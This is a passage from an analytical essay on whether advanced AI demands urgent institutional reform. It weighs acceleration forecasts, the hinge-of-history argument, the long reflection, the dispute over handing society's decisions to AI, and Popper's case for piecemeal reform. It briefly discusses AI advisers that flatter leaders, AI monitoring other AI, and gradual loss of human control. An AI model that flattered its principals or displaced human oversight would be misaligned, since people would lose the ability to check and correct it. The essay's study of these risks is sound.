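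The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so recent points may have been worth more than early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that researchers find the models much more valuable than before, and that research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the 15 per cent threshold. With both numbers this uncertain, the estimate is good evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average over those months, but weak evidence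 about the next year.

This doesn't refute the argument that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give only about an even chance to a self-accelerating loop, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and their conservative scenario doesn't assume one. A weak loop would mainly delay the point at which AI research effort matches human research effort.

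Cunningham and colleagues describe obstacles that could keep the loop weak. Better algorithms may help only with more computing power, and models may run short of good data. Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States.

They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. This is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue that progress could average a century in a decade even if medicine didn't advance, as long as mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. That defends their figure but weakens the case for urgency, because a century of progress in number theory would put little strain on courts or parliaments. The strain would come from particular inventions, such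 as software that finds security flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and institutions can't predict from an average rate of progress which will come first.

Forecasts of an acceleration in AI progress vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, the median expert in one survey gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark could be right even if progress never accelerates, because each improvement such a system makes may be harder than the last.

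Throughout this period, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked the same question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must pass robotics tests and a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to expose it as an AI. The community forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025, as MacAskill and Moorhouse report, and October 2032 by late July 2026. Forecasters therefore expected a longer wait after seventeen months of rapid progress on other tests. The robotics requirement may explain some of this, since AI could transform research long before it could assemble a model car.

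### Adoption could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects will spread over decades. A new method affects the economy only after someone turns it into a product, people start using it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step can happen only so fast, and better models speed up only some of them.

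Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned the factory floor and retrained workers and managers. *AI as a Constitutional Moment* gives the need for new plants as one reason electricity spread slowly and AI won't. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the slowest part was reorganising the work, which AI also requires.

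The limits are tighter where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand long trials. Self-driving cars also needed long trials, because developers could learn about rare dangers only by driving many miles.

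Adoption figures can overstate how much people use a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a century's worth of discoveries could arrive in a decade and remain largely unused for several more decades, giving institutions time to adjust.

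More recent evidence from companies supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Executives may be poor judges of small changes, and past use is weak evidence about systems that didn't yet exist. Still, they would be unlikely to give such answers if the economy were already transforming rapidly.

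The argument from slow adoption is weaker for AI companies themselves, because they know the technology best, don't need a regulator's approval to use it in research, and benefit immediately from any improvement. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months shows how quickly one such company can change its habits. An acceleration could therefore start in a few laboratories while most offices still worked as before.

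Some of the dangers also don't depend on wide adoption. Millions of firms must change how they work before AI can reshape the labour market, but a government could decide on its own to automate its police or army. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to expect that there will be years to adapt tax systems and labour law, but it is less reassuring about the few organisations whose early adoption of AI could put them beyond anyone else's control.

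### Is this the most important century in history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive period. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) examines the stronger claim that, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, those alive today are among the most influential. MacAskill measures influence by how much good people could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly, rather than investing them for later.

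His main objection is that, before looking at any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we are among the most influential people. Someone who knew nothing about their own strength should put their chance of being among the thousand strongest people in Britain at 1,000 in 66.4 million. By the same reasoning, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity spreads across the galaxy, the chance is far smaller.

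Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take a ratio of about ten million. A medical trial that barely meets the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI deserve vastly more weight than a well-run trial.

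He adds that the conclusion should make us suspicious of the reasoning behind it. A player who deals a shuffled pack in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at history's most important moment should suspect an error, because events close to us always seem large. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states at once, calling it the one moment in 10,000 ages. (He wasn't entirely wrong, since the conquest created the first Chinese empire, but the dynasty fell within a few years of his death.)

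The strength of the case depends heavily on the starting probability that this century is the most influential in history. Suppose history will last 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential. The starting probability for this century is then 0.01 per cent. Evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear if this century is the most influential than if it isn't would raise that to about 1 per cent. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about urgency because they began with different probabilities.

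Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, proposed a different starting point. If a decisive event can happen only once and has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each century, it is more likely to come early than late. A long future therefore doesn't make the chance of it happening this century negligible. Ord suggested using a Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical starting point for an unknown chance. After *n* centuries without the event, this prior gives a probability of 1 in 2*n* + 2 that it will happen in the next century. That is about 0.025 per cent if we count 2,000 centuries of human existence, or about 0.5 per cent if we count only the 100 centuries or so since farming began.

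That difference illustrates one of MacAskill's replies, that Ord's method is very sensitive to which people or periods we count. He also objects that the method would have predicted that the most influential people very likely lived in the past, and that it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest". Ord has the better case on this last point, because an event that locks in the future stops later people from being as influential, whereas a very funny person doesn't stop later people from being funnier. MacAskill agrees that some facts favour earlier people but thinks they belong with the evidence instead of the starting probability. Either treatment is reasonable if nobody counts the same fact twice.

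Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit considers the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive to fill the galaxy, in which case nobody would need to worry about extinction now.

The possibility of a short future can greatly raise the starting probability. If *N* is the number of centuries left, the correct method is to divide 1 by each possible value of *N* and then average the results, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity has ten centuries left and a 90 per cent chance that it has a million. The starting probability is then about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the short future. Dividing 1 by the average value of *N*, which is about 900,000, would wrongly give a probability of roughly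 one in 900,000.

| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (10,000 equally likely centuries) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.025% (Jeffreys prior, 2,000 past centuries) | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% (Jeffreys prior, 100 past centuries) | 4.7% | 33% |
| 1% (a 10% chance of only ten centuries left) | 9% | 50% |

The likelihood ratio is as doubtful as the starting probability. A ratio of 100 would be right if the signs of a turning point were certain to appear in the decisive century and appeared in only one ordinary century in a hundred. But people in the Reformation, the industrial revolution and both world wars could all have made a reasonable case that they were living in the decisive century. If one ordinary century in ten looks decisive to those living in it, the ratio is only 10.

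MacAskill's other argument is that influence has grown over time because knowledge has. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed witches could summon storms and accepted slavery as natural. Most of us would rather they had passed their money on to us than spent it on their own idea of a better future. If our descendants will know more than we do, perhaps we should pass our money on too. Mogensen replies that earlier people can affect everything later people do, which makes it odd to call them less influential. MacAskill avoids this only by excluding investment from his measure of influence, and Mogensen shows that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as investment. For example, spending time to create more altruists counts, but helping to spread a religion apparently doesn't.

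MacAskill himself gives what he considers the strongest argument on the other side. The world economy cannot keep growing at close to its present rate. If it grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. We therefore live in an unusual period of growth, and a period of rapid invention is more likely to include the inventions that matter most. He points out that this makes the present era special, but does not make this century more special than the next few.

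He wrote the paper for altruists deciding whether to spend their money now or invest it. The comparison with later centuries is important to them because, at a real return of 5 per cent a year, their savings would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. Citizens considering institutional reform can't save their votes or their right to strike for later, and a future regime that no longer needed them could ignore both. If they may soon lose that power, they have reason to act now, even if some later century matters more.

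MacAskill also complained in 2020 that the case for a turning point rested on informal arguments, and generally not on data or extrapolated trends. Five years later, he and Moorhouse made an argument that does extrapolate trends. It could still be wrong, but it deserves more weight than the arguments he was criticising. The historical argument is best used as a reason to demand this kind of evidence, and can't settle the matter without it.

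### Who benefits from a sense of urgency

O'Sullivan distrusts the demand for haste because, he argues, the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the people building it. In his view, the warnings help them raise enormous sums, support their claim to be humanity's protectors, and draw public attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

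O'Sullivan's most specific evidence is that the predicted date for human-level AI keeps moving back. Since at least the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised it within a couple of decades, and today's usual forecast is five to twenty years. O'Sullivan thinks this range is convenient for companies because it is soon enough to justify immediate investment but too distant for anyone to have to answer for the prediction.

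The record of failed forecasts is a good reason to doubt new ones, whatever the motives behind them, but it is a weaker reason when the new forecasts rest on measurements that earlier researchers lacked. Nobody in 1965 could plot the length of the tasks machines could complete and watch it double. The Metaculus forecast, however, fits O'Sullivan's description well, since its date moved back by more than two years in seventeen months.

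A motive to exaggerate should lower our trust in someone's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. Drug companies profit from favourable trials, and regulators respond by checking the data. Cunningham and colleagues similarly treated Anthropic's fourfold gain as an upper limit, and found even that too small for self-sustaining acceleration. Companies can also have a motive to play down urgency, because legislators who believed that dangerous systems were close might restrict them.

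O'Sullivan's criticism applies well to an executive who says that superintelligence is coming soon and that his company must therefore build it first. It applies less well to MacAskill and Moorhouse, because the measures they want would limit the leading companies. They call for institutions and policies that prevent extreme concentrations of power and keep frontier AI available to many parties.

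He is also right that a development can be close without being inevitable. Data centres, training runs and investments all require decisions, and people who treat the result as a natural event stop asking whether anyone should make those decisions. If people can still stop or redirect a development that is close, they have more reason to act quickly than if it were unstoppable.

O'Sullivan's claim that governments already give too much attention to future systems is less convincing. One of his main examples is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost eleven months before the essay appeared.

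Outsiders have to rely on AI companies' word partly because the companies keep the relevant figures private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets AI developers spend on running models to do research. They ask companies to publish that share, their progress in improving algorithms, and direct measures of AI's contribution to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces. These figures would help outsiders judge how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself without having to trust people with a financial stake in the answer.

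## Can the largest decisions wait, or be left to AI?

A short deadline for some decisions doesn't make the others urgent. If people in the future will know more than we do, the present generation might do best to survive, keep its options open and settle as little as possible. Some people who expect superintelligence hope to move faster by making sure it shares human aims and then leaving the other problems to it.

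### The long reflection

Aristotle thought hard about ethics and was ahead of his time on many issues, yet he defended slavery because he believed some people couldn't live well without it. MacAskill concludes that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes. If one generation permanently set civilisation's aims, it would make its own mistakes permanent too.

To avoid this, MacAskill and Ord proposed the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what it values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity has had the means to destroy itself since 1945. He puts the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. Under the proposal, humanity would first bring that risk close to zero,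 then reflect, and only then build the future it had chosen.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Humanity might survive for billions of years, so even a debate this long could take up only a small part of its future. Spending 10,000 years out of one billion is like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

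MacAskill (2026) has since loosened the proposal. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia, his broader idea of a society on track for a very good future. He also thinks it unwise to assume that the reflection must be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Stocker had already considered this possibility. By one estimate, all the human thought in history amounts to about 10^36 computer operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. It could match that history in a millionth of a second, though this helps only if moral questions can be answered by computation.

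### What a pause would have to prevent

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need something close to a world government. Many changes that are extremely hard to reverse come from millions of people making small choices that add up over a few decades, rather than from a single decision that somebody could forbid. Nobody decided, for example, that most people should live in cities. To stop such changes for centuries, a government would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely than it would to prevent a nuclear war.

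Hanson also fears that the pause would never end. People who had grown up in a static world of debate might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block that indefinitely, causing the lock-in that the process was designed to prevent.

Defenders could limit the pause to steps that nobody could ever undo, but somebody would still have to decide how hard a step must be to undo before it counts, because almost nothing short of extinction is strictly irreversible if people will make any sacrifice to reverse it. Most people would give up little under a ban on settling other stars. Under a ban on medicines that stop ageing, they would have to give up their own lives, and it is hard to imagine any government enforcing that for a century. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas, for a limited time,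 to think about especially important steps, which supports a modest version of the proposal but not a pause of 10,000 years.

Even a narrow ban could fail if a few rivals had strong reasons to break it. Stocker points out that the first group to settle the galaxy might gain more by leaving early than it would lose by cutting the reflection short. Knowing this, others would expect the pause to collapse and see less reason to wait. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold people back. Those institutions would also have to persuade some 500 generations to sacrifice for descendants more distant from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids.

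Stocker's most damaging objection is that people would have made several of the largest decisions before it was safe to reflect on them. To remove the risk of nuclear war, the world might need a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but how to organise the world is the kind of choice the reflection is supposed to examine. MacAskill has also suggested that people might enhance their own intellects before reflecting, but whether to alter human nature is another of the questions.

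Those decisions could also bias the reflection. Aristotle lived in a society that depended on slaves, and he failed to see that slavery was wrong. Stocker suggests that the philosophers of the long reflection might likewise be slow to see anything wrong with creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems if their society had come about that way.

A reflection that took days would avoid some of these problems, because nobody would have to wait 500 generations and rivals would have little time to break away. But people would first have to build a computer to do the reflecting, and, as Stocker says, they might make irreversible mistakes while building it. They would also have to decide whether to trust the computer's answer, whereas ten billion people who argued for 10,000 years would reach their own conclusions.

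### Would the better arguments win?

MacAskill wants society to organise its deliberations so that better arguments win over time. Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people seem to lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make things worse or not help enough. He adds that people also adopt moral views to gain status but can't admit it without losing some. He thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should be done, that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

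Some evidence suggests that AI can improve people's beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the AI succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. This is encouraging for disputes about facts, but it does little to answer Dai, because facts alone cannot settle how much liberty people should give up for equality. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people surrounded by persuasive AI may become more stubborn and ignore good arguments along with bad ones.

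There may be no single answer to find. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that real goods can exclude one another. Athens gave its citizens broad political participation and freedom from interference, while Sparta had kings, an aristocracy and compulsory military service. Each had admirable qualities, but no city could have been both. If Berlin was right, even a perfect reflection would end with several good but incompatible ways to live.

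But people can share a world without agreeing about the good life. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals and anyone may leave a community they dislike. Nobody there has to judge everyone else's arguments. This arrangement can't settle questions that need one answer for everyone, such as whether to build superintelligence, but voters already settle such questions without agreeing on who argued better. So Dai's objection is strong against a process of reflection that has to end in moral agreement, but much weaker against the more modest aim of leaving later generations a world in which they can still choose.

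### Leaving the problems to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a popular argument for working only on alignment, the task of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. According to this argument, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and all other preparations will have been pointless. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems.

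They accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that happens. Nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late, so they see limited value in preparing for either now.

But other problems could arise before superintelligence exists. A group that already held some power could use much weaker AI to take over a country. When superintelligence came, that group would control it, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. AI may also be able to disrupt public debate before anyone has AI good enough to protect it.

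Some problems will arrive late but can be solved only early. The norms governments are now forming on autonomous weapons could limit future drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed practically unchanged for almost sixty years. Well before superintelligence exists, voters and company boards may also choose the people who will control it, because politicians and chief executives usually serve for years.

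Even an aligned superintelligence could help only if the right people had access to it and listened. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Leaders also tend to choose advisers for loyalty and ideology, and they might likewise choose an AI adviser that flattered them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove obstacles to access, and developers to set standards for how AI advisers behave.

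Some of those standards would involve large political decisions. Suppose an AI system has instructions to follow the American Constitution and to obey the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide in advance how confident the system must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. The developers can't leave that decision to the AI, because its answer would depend on the values they had already trained into it. People therefore have to choose what the AI should care about and whom it should obey before they can delegate other decisions to it.

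### Agreements made before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Both could therefore gain by promising now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one had won, it would no longer have that reason to make the promise. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules if they didn't know their place in society.

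In an invented example, two rivals are racing for 100 units of resources, and the winner will take everything. Each values its holdings at the square root of the amount, because the first units go to food and defence and later ones to luxuries. All 100 units are therefore worth 10, and 50 units are worth about 7.1. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 5 to each of them, so both would agree beforehand to an equal split. After the race, the winner would refuse to split, because it would be giving up 10 for 7.1 and the loser would have nothing to offer in return.

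The chance of a good bargain starts to shrink before the race ends. As one side's prospects improve, it demands more.

| One side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Most its rival could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 units | 75 units |
| 80% | 64 units | 36 units |
| 99% | 98 units | 2 units |
| 100% | 100 units | 0 units |

Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If both rivals believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 64 units, but there are only 100 to share. Two governments that both expect to win may therefore fail to agree, even though an equal split would serve them better than the race.

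The example assumes that the more resources people have, the less they value each extra unit. A ruler who valued every unit equally would be indifferent between a guaranteed fifth of the resources and a one-in-five chance of getting them all, and one who wanted total domination would prefer the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that cooperation may make the total larger or safer, which could persuade the first ruler to share. If racing carried a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything and otherwise gave an even chance of winning 100 units, it would be worth only 40 units on average, less than the 50 from an equal split.

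A harder problem is that the winner would want to break its promise. A signed agreement alone wouldn't stop it, so the agreement would have to limit what the winner could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to make it harder for any one of them to take everything. But China would have little reason to be reassured by that. An agreement between the two superpowers would need its own means of enforcement, set up before either had won.

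The same reasoning applies within a country, where enforcement is easier because courts and police already exist. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist limits on it.

### The dispute over handover

Handover means letting AI systems take over the main decisions about society's future, rather than only advising the people who make them. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, spoke for himself on this subject in *The Silent Consensus*, his October 2026 Harvard lecture. He said that the most common vision of society's institutional future ends human primacy, though people seldom say so openly. He thinks people should keep control because they built civilisation, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism".

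According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, his remedies include not building some kinds of AI, restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine's reviewer objects that this would give a monopoly control of the technology. That is a serious drawback, since a plan meant to keep humans in charge could leave most people without a say.

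Meta's Alexandr Wang also rejected a handover to AI in a post on 22 November, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, made with the company's model Claude. In the post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote that he could hardly imagine people controlling unrestrained AI self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He wrote that "this path is not inevitable" in a second post, embedded in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

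If people can't control such a system and shouldn't hand society over to it, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build it. Wang didn't draw that conclusion, but he cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than AI self-improvement. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to.

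Three days later, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed humans would and should safely hand authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* notes that the report relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic disputed the report, and Amodei called the claim about his own views absurd. In his reply, quoted in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should refuse to trade self-determination for efficiency in either case.

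Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks AI should take over many tasks, but he wants limits on some, including building new AI systems without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* set his denial beside his late 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. He may have been consistent, since he could predict this outcome without recommending it. But if he expected it, opposing it in principle won't be enough to prevent it.

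OpenAI has made similar denials. In June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. The same post listed an automated AI researcher among the company's core goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

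The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that most AI leaders don't want a handover to AI, but complains that they have no other plan. Except for not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. One example he discusses is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak says the current path would quickly lead to a loss of control. His proposal needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

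Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it can break down gradually. A government might automate benefit claims, then policing, then the drafting of its budget. Each is a task, and ministers would still sign the documents, but eventually they might be unable to check the work or manage without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this can happen without anyone intending it, so sincere denials that AI is meant to govern offer little protection. A better test is whether officials could reject the AI's proposals and still run the country.

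Mowshowitz hasn't found a plan that could work, but he hasn't shown that none exists. Still, the people he is criticising have moved closer to his position than their public quarrel suggests. Barak's cap, Amodei's limits on self-improvement and Ball's wish not to build some systems would all hold back part of what AI companies could build. None of the three has yet explained who would enforce the limits against a company that ignored them.

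### Which decisions can wait

A decision can safely wait if nobody else will settle it first and people will still be able to make it later. Most questions about the ultimate aims of civilisation meet that test. Nobody needs to know this decade how many people should ever live, or which of several good ways of life is best, and later generations may understand these questions better.

Other large decisions can wait only if people make a smaller one now. For example, if some star systems will belong to whoever arrives first, delaying a decision on how to divide the stars favours whoever launches first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without widespread approval. States could sign that without agreeing on who should own anything. The legal status of conscious machines is similar. A full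 theory of consciousness can wait, but if companies build their businesses on owning billions of AI systems, they will fight any later attempt to give those systems rights. A temporary limit on creating such systems would keep the question open.

Delaying rules about power is risky. Limits on who may command automated forces, agreements to share the gains from superintelligence, and instructions for AI to refuse unlawful orders all depend on the consent of people who might later be strong enough to withhold it. Better advice from a future AI wouldn't help if those people controlled the AI. Societies can revise the details as they learn more, if the first rules leave someone other than the ruler able to change them.

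Whether to build superintelligence is a different kind of decision, because companies will settle it by default if they carry on as they are. Waiting delays cures and other benefits, but society can still build superintelligence later. Once it is built, there may be nobody with the power to change course.

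## Should institutions be redesigned as a whole or piece by piece?

If some rules about power can't wait, people will have to change institutions before they know what an ideal society looks like. They will also have to decide how much to change at once. One tradition starts from a picture of the finished society and works backwards, while another fixes the worst present problem and then moves on to the next. MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to both.

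### Popper's case for small reforms

The best-known utopian design is Plato's *Republic*. Utopians have a respectable argument for drawing up a blueprint of the ideal state before changing anything. They argue that rational action needs an aim, and that reformers who haven't settled on a final aim can't tell whether a given step leads towards it.

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He favoured piecemeal reform, which means fixing the most pressing problems one at a time, without a plan for the whole society. Reformers would draw up blueprints only for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism and the war that followed prompted him to write the book. He had already given much of his reasoning in a 1940 lecture, which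 the technology blogger leontrolski reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022).

If a new insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited and a legislature can adjust the scheme. Reformers who change one institution at a time can also see which change caused which result. Popper regarded every new tax or penal reform as an experiment of this kind within a working society.

A plan for the whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Rebuilding everything inconveniences many people for a long time, so the rulers have to ignore complaints. They end up suppressing reasonable complaints along with unreasonable ones, and can no longer find out whether the plan is working. The work will probably outlast them, and if their successors want a different society, everyone's sacrifices may have been for nothing. Small reforms need less force because people with different ideals can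 often agree that unemployment or sickness is bad.

Popper argued that engineers can plan entire factories only because they and their predecessors have already made all kinds of mistakes on earlier machines. Nobody has that experience of a society with advanced AI, so his argument is at least as strong now as it was in 1940.

Popper says that we cannot have the knowledge a utopian planner needs, but Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, argues that his only reason is that we have had too little practice, so more practice might supply it. Alexander thinks the Soviet Union tried this and failed. Its planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, and in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas were getting bigger and that chandeliers were heavy enough to pull out of the ceiling. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins, workers had to make all 1,000 even if only 800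 people died.

### Problems that affect one another

Alexander rejects utopian planning but thinks Popper overlooked the option of changing several connected institutions together without rebuilding the whole society. Alexander compares reform to crossing a mountain range, where each point is a combination of policies and its height is how well society does. Reformers who accept only changes that immediately improve society can end up on a low peak, with a higher one across the valley.

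Suppose a country in which machines do most of the work scores 50. If it pays everyone a public income and changes nothing else, its score falls to 45, because people now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it only gives citizens shares in AI companies, its score also falls to 45, because people without wages soon have to sell them. If it does both, its score rises to 70. A government that tried each reform separately would abandon both and end up back at 50.

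However, packages are harder to learn from. Ten yes-or-no reforms make 1,024 possible packages. If a country adopts one and wages fall, it is hard to tell which reform was responsible. Alexander's approach is therefore best when reformers already understand how the problems are connected, and Popper's when they don't.

AI weakens two assumptions behind Popper's case for piecemeal reform. The first is that people can reverse small reforms, which are safe only if they can. A decision to automate the army concerns one institution but may be irreversible. The second is that there is enough time for trial and error. During an acceleration like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, a five-year trial of a new tax might end in an economy very different from the one in which it began.

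### MacAskill's waystation

MacAskill agrees with Popper that utopias have a bad record, since each generation's perfect society has looked dreadful to its descendants. But he thinks piecemeal reform is insufficient when many huge problems arrive at once, because it offers no way to rank them. For example, the advice to fight the most urgent evil could support a government's decision either to accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner or to slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

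Viatopia is a waystation, and MacAskill argues that people can often recognise a good one without knowing the destination. For example, teenagers who don't know what they want to do can still see that an education will help, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground to look around.

More precisely, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely a well-informed observer would think each one. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with an even chance of each has an expected value of 50 and just qualifies. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −50 has an expected value of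 40 and does not qualify.

It is strange to describe a society with an even chance of extinction as being on track. MacAskill has a stricter definition for people who doubt that anyone can measure value on such a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

To say what a viatopia might contain, he adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. His provisional list for societies is:

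- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer, including keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

In a reply to the essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, switching from one to the other is useless or even harmful. He also pointed out that MacAskill hadn't mentioned concentrated power or wealth. That omission is serious, because a secure world dictatorship could have all five goods on the list. Only the extra conditions, such as keeping many futures possible, would rule it out.

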